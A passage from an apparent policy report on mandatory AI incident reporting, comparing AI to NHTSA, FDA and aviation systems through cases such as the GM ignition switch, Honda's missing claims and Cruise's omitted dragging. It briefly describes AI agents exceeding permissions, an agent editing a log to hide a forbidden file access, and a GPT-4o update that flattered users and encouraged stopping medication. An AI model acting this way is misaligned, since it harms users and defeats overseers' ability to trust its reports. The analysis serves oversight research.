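These findings are close to what a propensity rule would cover, and OpenAI had no obvious duty to publish them. It had originally planned to collect such cases and release them less often. Its new policy sets publication targets instead. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported the policy on the day it was announced, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes its three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is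 ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, possibly including a warning to outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

This reverses the usual order, in which the worst cases have the shortest deadlines. OpenAI's most complicated cases, which are likely to include its most serious, can take as long as the company thinks necessary. When news of the policy reached Canberra on 18 September, an adviser in the minister's office asked which track the Medicare breach was on. The answer mattered because on the slow track OpenAI could have spent 29 days investigating without missing any target.

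### Fast reports and verified reports

It is reasonable to want a company to check first, because an unverified report may give the wrong cause, alarm people needlessly or take up the time of officials who have better leads. Lehane said that some governments want "a really deep analysis" before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Singapore is in the second group, and its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, has asked AI companies to share details immediately.

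NHTSA's experience suggests that companies with good records can usually file reports within five days that are good enough to act on. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance systems and about 4% of those on automated driving systems. The second figure is lower because automated vehicles tend to carry more sensors and record more data. These aren't error rates, since only some kinds of new information require an update.

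AI developers have good records too, but they may need longer to interpret them. A log can show that an agent opened a file while leaving open whether its instructions allowed it to. Monitors also raise false alarms, which crashes rarely do. Suppose a developer's monitors produce 1,000 alerts in a month, of which ten are real. Its engineers can dismiss half of the false alarms within five days and 95% of them within 15. If the law lets a company drop any alert it has dismissed before the report is due, the results are:

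| Deadline | Reports filed | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Five days from the alert | 505 | 10 |
| 15 days from the alert | About 60 | 10 |
| Any time after the company confirms the case | 10 | 10, but with no latest date |

Under the 15-day version, officials get some false alarms, but every real case reaches them by day 15, even if the company is still undecided. So a fairly long deadline that starts early can be better than a very short one that starts late. The figures are invented, and a regulator would want to know how quickly developers can really sort their alerts.

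Fifteen days would be too long if the behaviour had already affected someone else's systems. Services Australia needed to fix a vulnerability in its website, and could have started with only the address of the affected page and a rough account of the method. Its server logs also contained evidence that OpenAI lacked.

Publication can come later than a confidential warning, because the urgent step is telling the victim and the regulator. Staff at Services Australia worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and planned to ask it not to do so without mutual agreement.

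The length of the deadline should also depend on how fast the technology changes. NHTSA collects reports of less serious crashes monthly rather than quarterly, partly because manufacturers can change driving software remotely at any time, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). AI developers can also change a model on their own servers at any time, which is a reason not to give them a quarterly deadline either.

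### Reporting in stages

The usual compromise is to require a short report early and the rest later. The rules for drugs and crashes work this way, as do the European Commission's deadlines for serious incidents.

In the constructed example, a first report on day 5 could give the agent's version, the number of runs flagged (12 of 2,000), the test conditions, and whether anyone outside the company was affected. It would say that engineers had not yet confirmed the behaviour, so the company would not have to claim more than it knew. A second report, soon after day 6, would confirm the behaviour and correct the count if some of the flags were wrong. A third, after day 20, would give the managers' assessment and any new restrictions on the agent. The regulator would have two weeks to ask questions before the managers decided anything.

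OpenAI could have handled the Medicare breach in the same way. By 12 August its security team had enough information to document what had happened. It was reasonable to keep investigating whether the agent had reached patient records, and OpenAI could have said in a first message that it did not yet know.

Companies that are allowed to report in stages may still report late. Drug companies are allowed to send the FDA an incomplete case, yet about a tenth of their reports in the Ma study were late. Lawyers may dislike putting an uncertain statement on record, and engineers may be embarrassed to send one. Companies tend to fear that they will be punished more for correcting a report than for sending it late, so regulators can help by treating an honest correction as routine and a late first report as an offence.

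The opposite danger is that a company will file two vague lines to meet the deadline and then stop. A rule can prevent this by listing the few facts that a first report must contain and setting dates for the later stages. It should also let a company withdraw a report that turns out to be wrong, if it gives a reason, so that open cases don't pile up at the regulator. Reporting in stages takes more work than filing a single report, which is an argument for using it only for findings that would be serious if true.

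### When has a company discovered a rate?

Evidence about a failure rate builds up gradually, whereas a crash happens at a specific time. Suppose a developer runs its 2,000 tests at 200 a day, and the law requires a report once the whole 95% interval for the failure rate is above 0.2%.

| End of day | Runs so far | Failures so far | Observed rate | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
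| 2 | 400 | 2 | 0.50% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 600 | 3 | 0.50% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 0.63% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.60% | 0.34% |

The same test of the same model can give three possible discovery dates. The observed rate is above 0.2% from the start, but the evidence first meets the legal standard at the end of day 4. A developer that waits for the full set of results will see that the standard has been met on day 10. If nobody analyses the results for another three weeks, the developer could claim to have discovered the tendency on day 31.

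Counting from day 4, which looks like the strictest option, would require developers to check their results every day, and frequent checking produces false alarms. In standard statistical theory, if researchers repeat a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm ten times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check, but a rule without this correction would penalise the developers who check most often.

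A better starting point would be the end of the planned set of tests, whether or not anyone had analysed the results. In this example the tests end on day 10, so a 15-day limit would end on day 25. The developer would choose the number of runs in advance, and the deadline would have to give a competent team enough time to do the analysis. A developer could try to delay the report by planning an enormous set of tests, so the law would also need to set a maximum testing period, after which the developer must analyse whatever results it has. For the gravest behaviour, where one occurrence is enough to require a report, the deadline can start with the first alert.

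This would not work as well for old records. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data from billions of runs, with AI systems flagging material for people to examine. It would be unreasonable to treat the company as knowing everything in that archive from the moment it was stored. But a law could count the deadline from a later point in the review, such as when the software flagged the Medicare run or when a person first read the record. The flag is the closest equivalent to unverified notice under the crash order. Counting from the first reading is fairer to a company with many false alarms, provided it can't leave the flags unread.

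Companies can evidently date their findings, since OpenAI gave a discovery date for each incident in the table above, including one that involved 27 separate summaries. But OpenAI assigned those dates itself, after the fact. If the law required developers to automatically record when a monitor raised each flag, when someone opened it and when the team reached a conclusion, a regulator could check whether the deadline had started earlier than the company claimed.

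## Whether regulators can find dangers in the reports

Even a timely report is of little use unless someone at the regulator recognises the danger in it. Regulators may miss a danger because few relevant cases reach them, or because the important reports are hard to find among thousands of unhelpful ones. Drug regulators face both problems. NHTSA also missed a deadly fault in General Motors cars despite receiving evidence of it for more than a decade.

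### Cases that nobody reports

A drug maker can pass on only the cases it hears about, and most reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, cites work by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Hazell and Shakir compared voluntary reports with the number of reactions that hospitals and general practices found, or would have expected to find, when they monitored patients. A more recent paper, *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Developed and Developing Countries*, cites research putting the figure at up to 95%. Both papers take their upper estimates from other studies, so the figures don't show whether reporting has improved.

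Doctors fail to report severe reactions too. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, or about 27. Staff at one Australian centre did better, reporting 71.6% of severe skin reactions but fewer than half of cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

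Under-reporting delays the discovery of a problem. Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 10,000 and doctors report 6% of cases. Analysts who wait for three reports will, on average, get them only after 50 patients have had the reaction and half a million have taken the drug.

Some people don't report a danger because they don't recognise it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on How to Improve Reporting* describes a survey in which 50 of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported suspected reactions. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said in effect that they had never noticed one. The same problem would affect users' reports about AI, since a person deceived by a model doesn't know there is anything to report. Tests are less vulnerable to this problem because the developer's software can record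 every run, although the developer can still withhold the results.

### Reports that contain little information

The FDA has had the opposite problem with trials of unapproved drugs, where companies send it too many uninformative reports. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* quotes an official named Jarow, who complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often and said that only 14% of the expedited reports sent to the agency's oncology office were informative. A study by FDA staff is titled *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*. Cancer patients often become seriously ill whatever drug they are taking, so the proportion of informative reports may be higher in other fields.

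The FDA had tried to prevent this with the standard of causation in its 2010 rule, but companies still have an obvious reason to report too much. They could be penalised for leaving out an important case, and they lose little by sending an unnecessary one. Most of the extra work falls on the people who read the reports, including officials and the doctors running the trials. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA authors urged companies to find and correct the causes of over-reporting. A cancer specialist who responded to the study proposed standard electronic forms with predetermined terms.

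If 14% of reports are informative, staff must read about seven to find one. This is tolerable if each report takes a few minutes to read and the informative one could save lives. It becomes dangerous when there are so many reports that staff stop reading carefully. For an AI regulator, the number of reports per trained reader would matter more than the percentage that are useful.

Officials also need to keep track of what they have found. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the FDA's database of drug safety issues had incomplete, late and inaccurate entries. These problems made it harder for the agency to oversee marketed drugs systematically.

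### The General Motors ignition switch

From February 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 a compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. The fullest account of what the regulator knew is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation (DOT). The office audits the department, which includes NHTSA.

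Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports from sources other than dealers, and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries, on the models it later recalled. Car owners sent 9,266 complaints. Most of these probably had nothing to do with the ignition switch, but some described the fault exactly. In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt forwarded a letter she had written to GM about a service manager who had turned off the ignition by knocking her keychain with his knee. She called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

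The reports were hard to connect because they were filed under different headings. Vehicle makers had 24 codes to cover cars that may contain more than 15,000 components. NHTSA's analysts declined to advise companies on which code to use, and the agency's contractors made mistakes when they entered complaints from the public.

| What NHTSA received | Category | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 complaint: engine stopped when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch | NHTSA's contractors |
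| 2005 field report: car stalled when the driver's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling | GM |
| Dealer bulletin, uploaded in 2007: key could turn by accident and cut the electrical systems | Steering | GM |
| 2007 field report: ignition turned off when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical | GM |
| Report of a fatal crash, with police evidence about the switch | None of the listed systems | GM |

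An analyst counting reports by category would have found this one fault spread across several categories, partly because a report could describe the cause (the switch), the immediate effect (a stalled engine) or the eventual harm (an air bag that failed to inflate). NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire" to keep a report out of the fire category.

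NHTSA's staff also missed the connection when a single document stated it. After a fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the ignition had probably slipped out of position and prevented the air bags from inflating. He had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off. GM gave his report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two employees of its defects office reviewed the file, and neither recorded the link. NHTSA's crash investigators had suggested the same explanation in April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed the investigators' report.

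In November 2007 a panel considered whether to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and another GM car, the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes and four deaths. The panel declined, partly because its members attributed the failures to drivers not wearing seat belts and cars leaving the road. One investigator also argued that complaints about air bags were no more frequent for these cars than for similar ones. The panel wanted staff to watch for further cases, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

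Complaint rates can mislead regulators, even though they are a reasonable statistic to use. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. A driver whose air bag has never had to inflate has no reason to complain about it, so complaints were a poor measure of this fault. An AI regulator that relied on user complaints could likewise overlook rare but dangerous behaviour.

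In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Over the next seven quarters NHTSA received 13 air bag reports that the auditors thought might relate to the switch. Its staff reviewed only one of them before the recall, and did not realise until afterwards that the software had skipped the others.

### Too few people and no baseline

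By 2014 NHTSA was receiving nearly 78,000 consumer complaints a year, or about 330 each working day. One employee did the first screening. He spent about half his time on other work and decided on each complaint within seconds. He forwarded about 10% to eight colleagues for closer review. In the year or so before the GM recall, he forwarded only 3% of the complaints about the affected cars (27 of 926).

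Three of the people assigned to air bag problems had no training in air bags. The staff who interpreted statistical tests of the early warning data had no training in statistics. One test gave different results when rerun on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers did not treat it as a problem.

NHTSA had also not consistently worked out what its test results would look like if there were no defects. Without that baseline, its staff could not tell a meaningful rise from ordinary variation. The constructed steering example used similar cars from other makers as the baseline, but the real data had no such reliable comparison because each manufacturer categorised its reports differently.

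The auditors' findings show that collecting more data would not have been enough, because the reports had already reached people who didn't know what to look for. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew about the switch, so their findings don't settle how much of the blame belongs to NHTSA.

### What changed after the audit

The auditors made 17 recommendations, and NHTSA accepted all of them. By November 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) had closed 12 of them. Several of the changes addressed failures in the GM case. NHTSA gave manufacturers a template for field reports and began to review how they collected their data. If an employee monitoring a possible defect leaves, a manager must now reassign the task.

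Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the quality and analysis of early warning data. The auditors had asked NHTSA to decide which test scores were statistically significant signs of a defect. NHTSA replied that it could not set such criteria with its existing data. The auditors wanted to see the basis for this claim, but if NHTSA was right, the data were weak as well as the analysis. An AI regulator that copied the quarterly reports without fixing the categories could have the same problem.

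Training took longer to improve. In February 2016 a follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its defect investigators but had not carried it out.

A later audit found that the office was bigger but still slow. In the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), auditors sampled investigations opened in three different years:

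| Measure | 2018–2019 sample | 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that missed their time targets | 26 of 27 | 7 of 8 |
| Average length of a preliminary evaluation (target: 120 days) | 617 days | 296 days |
| Investigations still open when auditors examined them | 11 of 27 | 4 of 8 |

The shorter average for 2021 may not reflect real progress, because half of those investigations were unfinished and their durations were still increasing. NHTSA's defect staff grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet the agency opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses as before. Staff also failed to give 41% of potential defects a priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks.

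The number of investigations is an imperfect measure of NHTSA's work. In 2019 the agency opened 88 investigations of all kinds but oversaw 966 recalls, and the auditors noted that manufacturers often began a recall after talking to NHTSA, before any formal investigation. The delays are harder to excuse. If a preliminary evaluation of an AI model took 617 days, many models would be out of use before it ended, even if the developer had filed its report within five days.

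### Reports that led to action

The GM case is also evidence for the value of early warning data. In March 2007, almost seven years before the recall, an NHTSA analyst used the data to flag a pattern of air bags failing to inflate in Cobalts. NHTSA's staff prepared three proposals to investigate problems with the Cobalt and the Ion, and auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General found that early warning data supported each one. The data pointed to a suspect car, though not to the faulty part, and a better investigation at that point might have saved lives.

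About 70% of NHTSA's investigations from 2011 and 2012 eventually led to recalls, partly because the agency preferred to open cases that were likely to succeed. The recall rate shows that investigations can work, but it doesn't show how many began with manufacturers' reports, and NHTSA relied mainly on consumer complaints to find problems.

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA stated that crash-order reports about Level 2 driver assistance had "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", and gave this as a reason to keep collecting them. The claim is plausible, but NHTSA did not identify the investigations or explain what it would have missed without the reports, so it is weaker evidence than a recall traced to a particular report.

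Reporting has been more clearly successful for vaccines. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that researchers first discovered several vaccine side effects through the American reporting system, VAERS. Officials search its reports for combinations of a vaccine and a reaction that appear unusually often. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think officials could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

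Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS, the US database of vaccine side-effect reports, with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that oversees lenders. The bureau sends each complaint to the company, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. A company may answer a customer's complaint and still continue the practice that caused it.

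Informal reports from users have exposed at least one dangerous fault in an AI model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had become dangerously agreeable. It validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. But the complaints spread quickly online because the problem affected many people at once and made for entertaining posts. Dai and colleagues warn that social media may miss a fault that affects only a few users or is harder to show in a short post.

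### Counting events without knowing how much use there was

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in one quarter of AI agents deleting customers' files, and 80 in the next. It can't tell from these numbers whether the agents have become more dangerous. The expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times r \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks the agents performed, $r$ is the rate at which they deleted files, and $q$ is the share of deletions that someone reported. If $N$ doubled, the agents are as safe as before. If $r$ doubled, they are twice as dangerous. If $q$ doubled, perhaps because of a news story, people are simply reporting more of what was already happening.

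Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe the same three sources of confusion in public databases of AI incidents. They tested how much they could learn about self-driving cars in California from the data. The state requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year, so collisions can be measured against miles driven.

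News coverage was a very poor substitute for compulsory reports when the researchers compared California's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, while California received at least one collision report every month.

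Abraham and colleagues also divided the incidents in the database by miles driven. The number of incidents was almost flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. They interpret this as growth in driving rather than worsening safety. But if there were no real change, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak. Mileage is still worth collecting, because nobody could check whether the rate had changed without it.

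The federal crash order does not require companies to report mileage, so a company's monthly crash total can rise simply because it has put more cars on the road. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can request mileage when it investigates. Leaving mileage out is reasonable if the aim is to find individual crashes that deserve attention, because one alarming crash may be enough to reveal a defect.

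The proportional reporting ratio for drugs has the same gap, since it doesn't count the patients who take the drug. AI developers can more easily supply a denominator, at least for models they run on their own servers.

### What test results add

Regulators can learn far more from 12 test failures than from 12 reports of a drug reaction, because test results include the number of runs and the developer can observe the outcome of each one. Suppose a developer has told the regulator that its agent exceeds its permissions in 0.1% of runs. The regulator would then expect two failures in 2,000 runs of the same tests. If the developer reports 12, as in the constructed example, chance is a very poor explanation, since 12 or more failures would occur less than once in 700,000 such sets of tests if the 0.1% rate were correct.

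The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks provide a real comparison. The ratio of GPT-6 Astra's rate to GPT-5.6 Sol's is

$$\frac{29.2}{6.3} \approx 4.6$$

If the institute gave both models the same tasks and tools, this is a fair comparison of how they behaved in that setting. It doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra would cause 4.6 times as many attacks in ordinary use, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on.

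A regulator also can't tell from the percentages alone how precise the ratio is. If each model had 48 runs, 14 attacks and 3 attacks would produce these percentages, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.4 to 15. With 4,800 runs each and the same percentages, it would be about 4.1 to 5.3. These run counts are hypothetical, but the difference in interval width is why a regulator should ask for the number of runs and failures instead of accepting a percentage.

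Comparing companies is harder because each designs its own tests. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pointed out, a measured rate depends on the mix of situations. In the following constructed example, two developers test their agents on ordinary tasks and on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour:

| | Failures on ordinary tasks | Failures on provocative tasks | Share of provocative tasks | Overall failure rate |
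|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1% | 20% | 80% | 16.2% |
| Developer B | 2% | 30% | 20% | 7.6% |

Developer A's agent is safer on both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is more than twice as high because the company gives it harder tests. A regulator that ranked companies by their overall rates would reward Developer B for easier tests. Even within one kind of task, results could differ because one company allowed its agent more steps, gave it more powerful tools or defined a failure more broadly.

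Reporting the rates for each type of task separately would help, and a shared set of tests would help more. The regulator would have to keep some of the shared tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The regulator could still use a company's own tests to compare successive versions of a model, as long as the company did not change the tests.

### What an AI regulator would need

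Regulators first need common categories, and the ignition switch case shows why a short list of codes is not enough. Suppose an agent edits a log to hide that it opened a forbidden file. One developer might classify this as deception, another as exceeding permissions and a third as a security fault. The form should let developers choose several categories and have separate fields for what the model did, what made it possible and what resulted. It should also include a written account that staff can search. The regulator should answer questions about how to classify a case, which NHTSA's analysts would not do.

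Each report must identify the exact version of the model. OpenAI's update in April 2025 changed how GPT-4o behaved without changing the name most users saw. A regulator that grouped reports under "GPT-4o" would have mixed conversations from before and after the update, making the change harder to detect. The report should also include the instructions a business gives the model and the tools it connects, because these can matter as much as the version.

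The regulator also needs the number of runs and the conditions for each test result, and the total number of tasks for each count of events in ordinary use. It should check automatically that its software has read every file, and return any it cannot process. If NHTSA's system had done this in 2012, GM could have resent its reports in a format that worked.

The regulator's staff must be able to reproduce a finding. Dai and colleagues note that only some reports contain enough information to recreate a problem, and that an outside organisation may know almost nothing about a system beyond what is in the reports. An AI regulator would therefore need access to the relevant version of the model, and the power to demand it if the developer refused. It would also need staff who understand both AI agents and statistics. NHTSA's experience shows the risk of leaving technical checks to people without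 the right training. One of its screeners could not smell exhaust fumes in a car where investigators later measured enough carbon monoxide to cause headaches and nausea.

Reproducing a rare tendency takes many attempts. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 0.6% of runs, officials would need about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If they did only 50 runs, they would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the developer had raised a false alarm.

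## Whether companies report fully and truthfully

Regulators will miss what companies leave out of their reports, however carefully they read them. Companies have a reason to leave out flaws, or to avoid looking for them, because a safety report can be used as evidence against the company that files it, and the company that looks hardest usually has the most to report.

Suppose two developers each release an agent that exceeds its permissions in 0.6% of runs. One runs 2,000 tests and sees about 12 failures. The other runs 100 tests and has a slightly better than even chance of seeing none, in which case it can truthfully report that it found nothing. The more careful developer has to tell the regulator about its failures, and anyone who later sues it can use its records to show that it knew. Next time, it may be tempted to keep quiet or to test less.

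### Honda's missing claims

Between 2003 and 2014 Honda failed to send NHTSA 1,729 claims and notices of deaths and injuries that it should have included in its early warning reports. It reported 1,144 others, according to answers published by Honda (2014), so NHTSA received about 40% of the total.

Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes 431 of the omissions to faulty records and software. For instance, if staff left the date of a written claim blank, the system skipped the case. The other 1,298 resulted from how Honda read the rule, which covers a notice "received by a manufacturer". Honda took this to exclude documents that its own staff had sought out. If a customer phoned about an injury and a Honda investigator then collected the police report, Honda did not count the police report as notice. Under this reading, Honda could investigate a death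 without having to report it. If an AI law covered only information a company "receives", the company could similarly argue that the law excluded the results of its own tests.

A Honda employee noticed the problem in 2011, but apparently nobody followed up. NHTSA told Honda in January 2012 that it was under-reporting, and Honda looked into the matter without resolving it. It did not order an audit until September 2014, when NHTSA was investigating dangerous airbags made by Takata. Honda disclosed the audit after the Center for Auto Safety accused it of failing to report at least two incidents (Claims Journal, *Honda Starts Third Party Audit Into Injuries and Deaths*, 2014). NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on 30 October, almost three years after its first warning (*NHTSA's Honda EWR Reporting*, 2014).

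Honda called the errors inadvertent. That is believable for the early years, but less so after January 2012, when the company knew its reports were incomplete.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda admitted the violations and agreed to pay $70 million, half for failing to report death and injury claims and half for leaving out warranty claims and other data. When the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced the penalty on 8 January 2015, it noted that Congress had capped fines at $35 million for each series of violations. The $35 million fine for death and injury claims came to about $20,000 per missing claim. Once a company reached the cap, further omissions of the same kind did not increase its fine. The government wanted Congress to raise the cap to $300 million.

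### Fiat Chrysler's missing brands

NHTSA noticed an apparent discrepancy in Fiat Chrysler's early warning reports and told the company about it in late July 2015, according to a statement reproduced in Autoblog's *FCA US under-reported death and injury claims to NHTSA* (2015). The company investigated and found that it had significantly under-reported deaths, injuries and other information.

FCA US's *Statement* (2015) gives the company more of the credit. It attributes the discovery to closer scrutiny of its reporting after a settlement with NHTSA over recalls, and does not mention the agency's warning. The accounts are compatible, since the company may have known where to look because of the warning. Either way, it found the problem only when it was already in trouble with NHTSA.

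NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015) dates Fiat Chrysler's reporting violations back to 2003. The main causes were software that failed to recognise reportable information and a failure to add new brands to the reporting system. The company agreed to pay $70 million, on top of a $105 million penalty over its recalls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015).

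A regulator can look for some gaps of this kind automatically. It has reason to question a car brand that sells thousands of cars and never has a complaint, or a developer that never reports a flagged session from a widely used AI model. The check works only if the regulator knows how much people use each product.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

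At the time, NHTSA's crash order required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise did not mention the dragging in either report. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise records that the company first reported it on 3 November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

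Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before it filed the first report, so it had not concealed the dragging completely. In an investigation report that Cruise (2024) submitted to California's utilities regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's staff planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

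Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not meant to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes the firm's criticism of Cruise's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude to officials. But Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

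Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission deserves more weight than the conclusion of a law firm that Cruise had hired, although companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises.

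Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The state utilities regulator imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company developing robotaxis. Losing the permit harmed Cruise much more, and it cut a large part of its workforce after the suspension and a recall. AI developers in the United States generally need no permit to release a model, so regulators there have no equivalent sanction.

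NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required information that the crash order does not. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage, its important software changes and its cars' significant traffic violations, including those that only the company had observed. The requirement to report violations is close to a duty to report propensities, because it covers behaviour that causes no crash, such as running a red light without hitting anyone. NHTSA obtained these terms only after Cruise had filed an incomplete report.

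### Evidence from outside the company

Evidence that somebody could compare with company reports exposed reporting failures at Honda, Fiat Chrysler and Cruise. Campaigners knew of people hurt by Takata airbags, NHTSA noticed an oddity in Fiat Chrysler's data, and a video showed what Cruise's written account omitted. A propensity finding may leave no evidence outside the developer's logs, so a law would have to require developers to keep those logs and let someone else examine them.

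Reports from several sources give a fuller picture than reports from one, even when everybody is honest. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Business customers and outside testers could play a similar role for AI, though only for behaviour they can see.

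### Protection in aviation and on the railways

Another approach is to make honest reporting less risky. Fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals don't report safety problems, according to Wei and Heim, and it can persist even when reports are anonymous.

American aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, makes people less afraid to report by removing names and limiting the FAA's use of the reports for enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. It has received over 40,000 reports a year on average, and some contain information that no other source provides.

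This is strong evidence that protection encourages people to report, but it doesn't show what share of problems they report, or that companies would incriminate themselves if given the same promise. Many of the reports come from individual pilots and controllers, while airlines have separate legal duties to report certain accidents. The closest equivalent for AI would be a confidential channel for engineers alongside a compulsory one for their employers.

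NASA also collected the reports for the similar rail programme, but fewer than 3% of railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to persuade most companies to join.

Besides competition and secrecy among AI developers, Wei and Heim give three reasons to expect AI to resemble rail:

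- General-purpose models can cause harm in many industries, so a reporting system would involve far more organisations than aviation's does.
- Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in AI companies.
- The FAA works closely with the airlines, and a similar relationship in AI could leave the regulator serving the companies it oversees.

Competition cannot be the whole explanation, since airlines compete too. The lack of unions may matter more, because an engineer who reports a problem has no organisation to turn to if a manager breaks a promise of protection. Relying on goodwill has also caused problems in health care, where CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

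### What compulsory breach reporting achieved

Kesari's 2023 study of data breaches gives some of the few numerical estimates of compulsory reporting's effects. According to Wei and Heim, it found 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints on average, and 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches in states that closed the loophole for encrypted data. The state AI laws' exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception could become a similar loophole if developers classified too many tests this way.

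Comparing states with different laws can show whether complaints fell where the rules were stricter. Ruling out other causes is harder, because a state that tightens its reporting rules may also improve security or enforcement at about the same time. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, because many victims never complain. The two percentages also measure different kinds of complaint, so adding them would be wrong.

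The findings don't show what share of breaches companies reported, or whether their reports were accurate. Breaches also have victims, who may notice a strange charge on a bank statement and complain even if the company reports nothing. A withheld test result has no such victim, so compulsory reporting might do less to make AI developers careful.

### Making honesty pay

A company that cares only about money will report a flaw if

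$$R < p(L + F)$$

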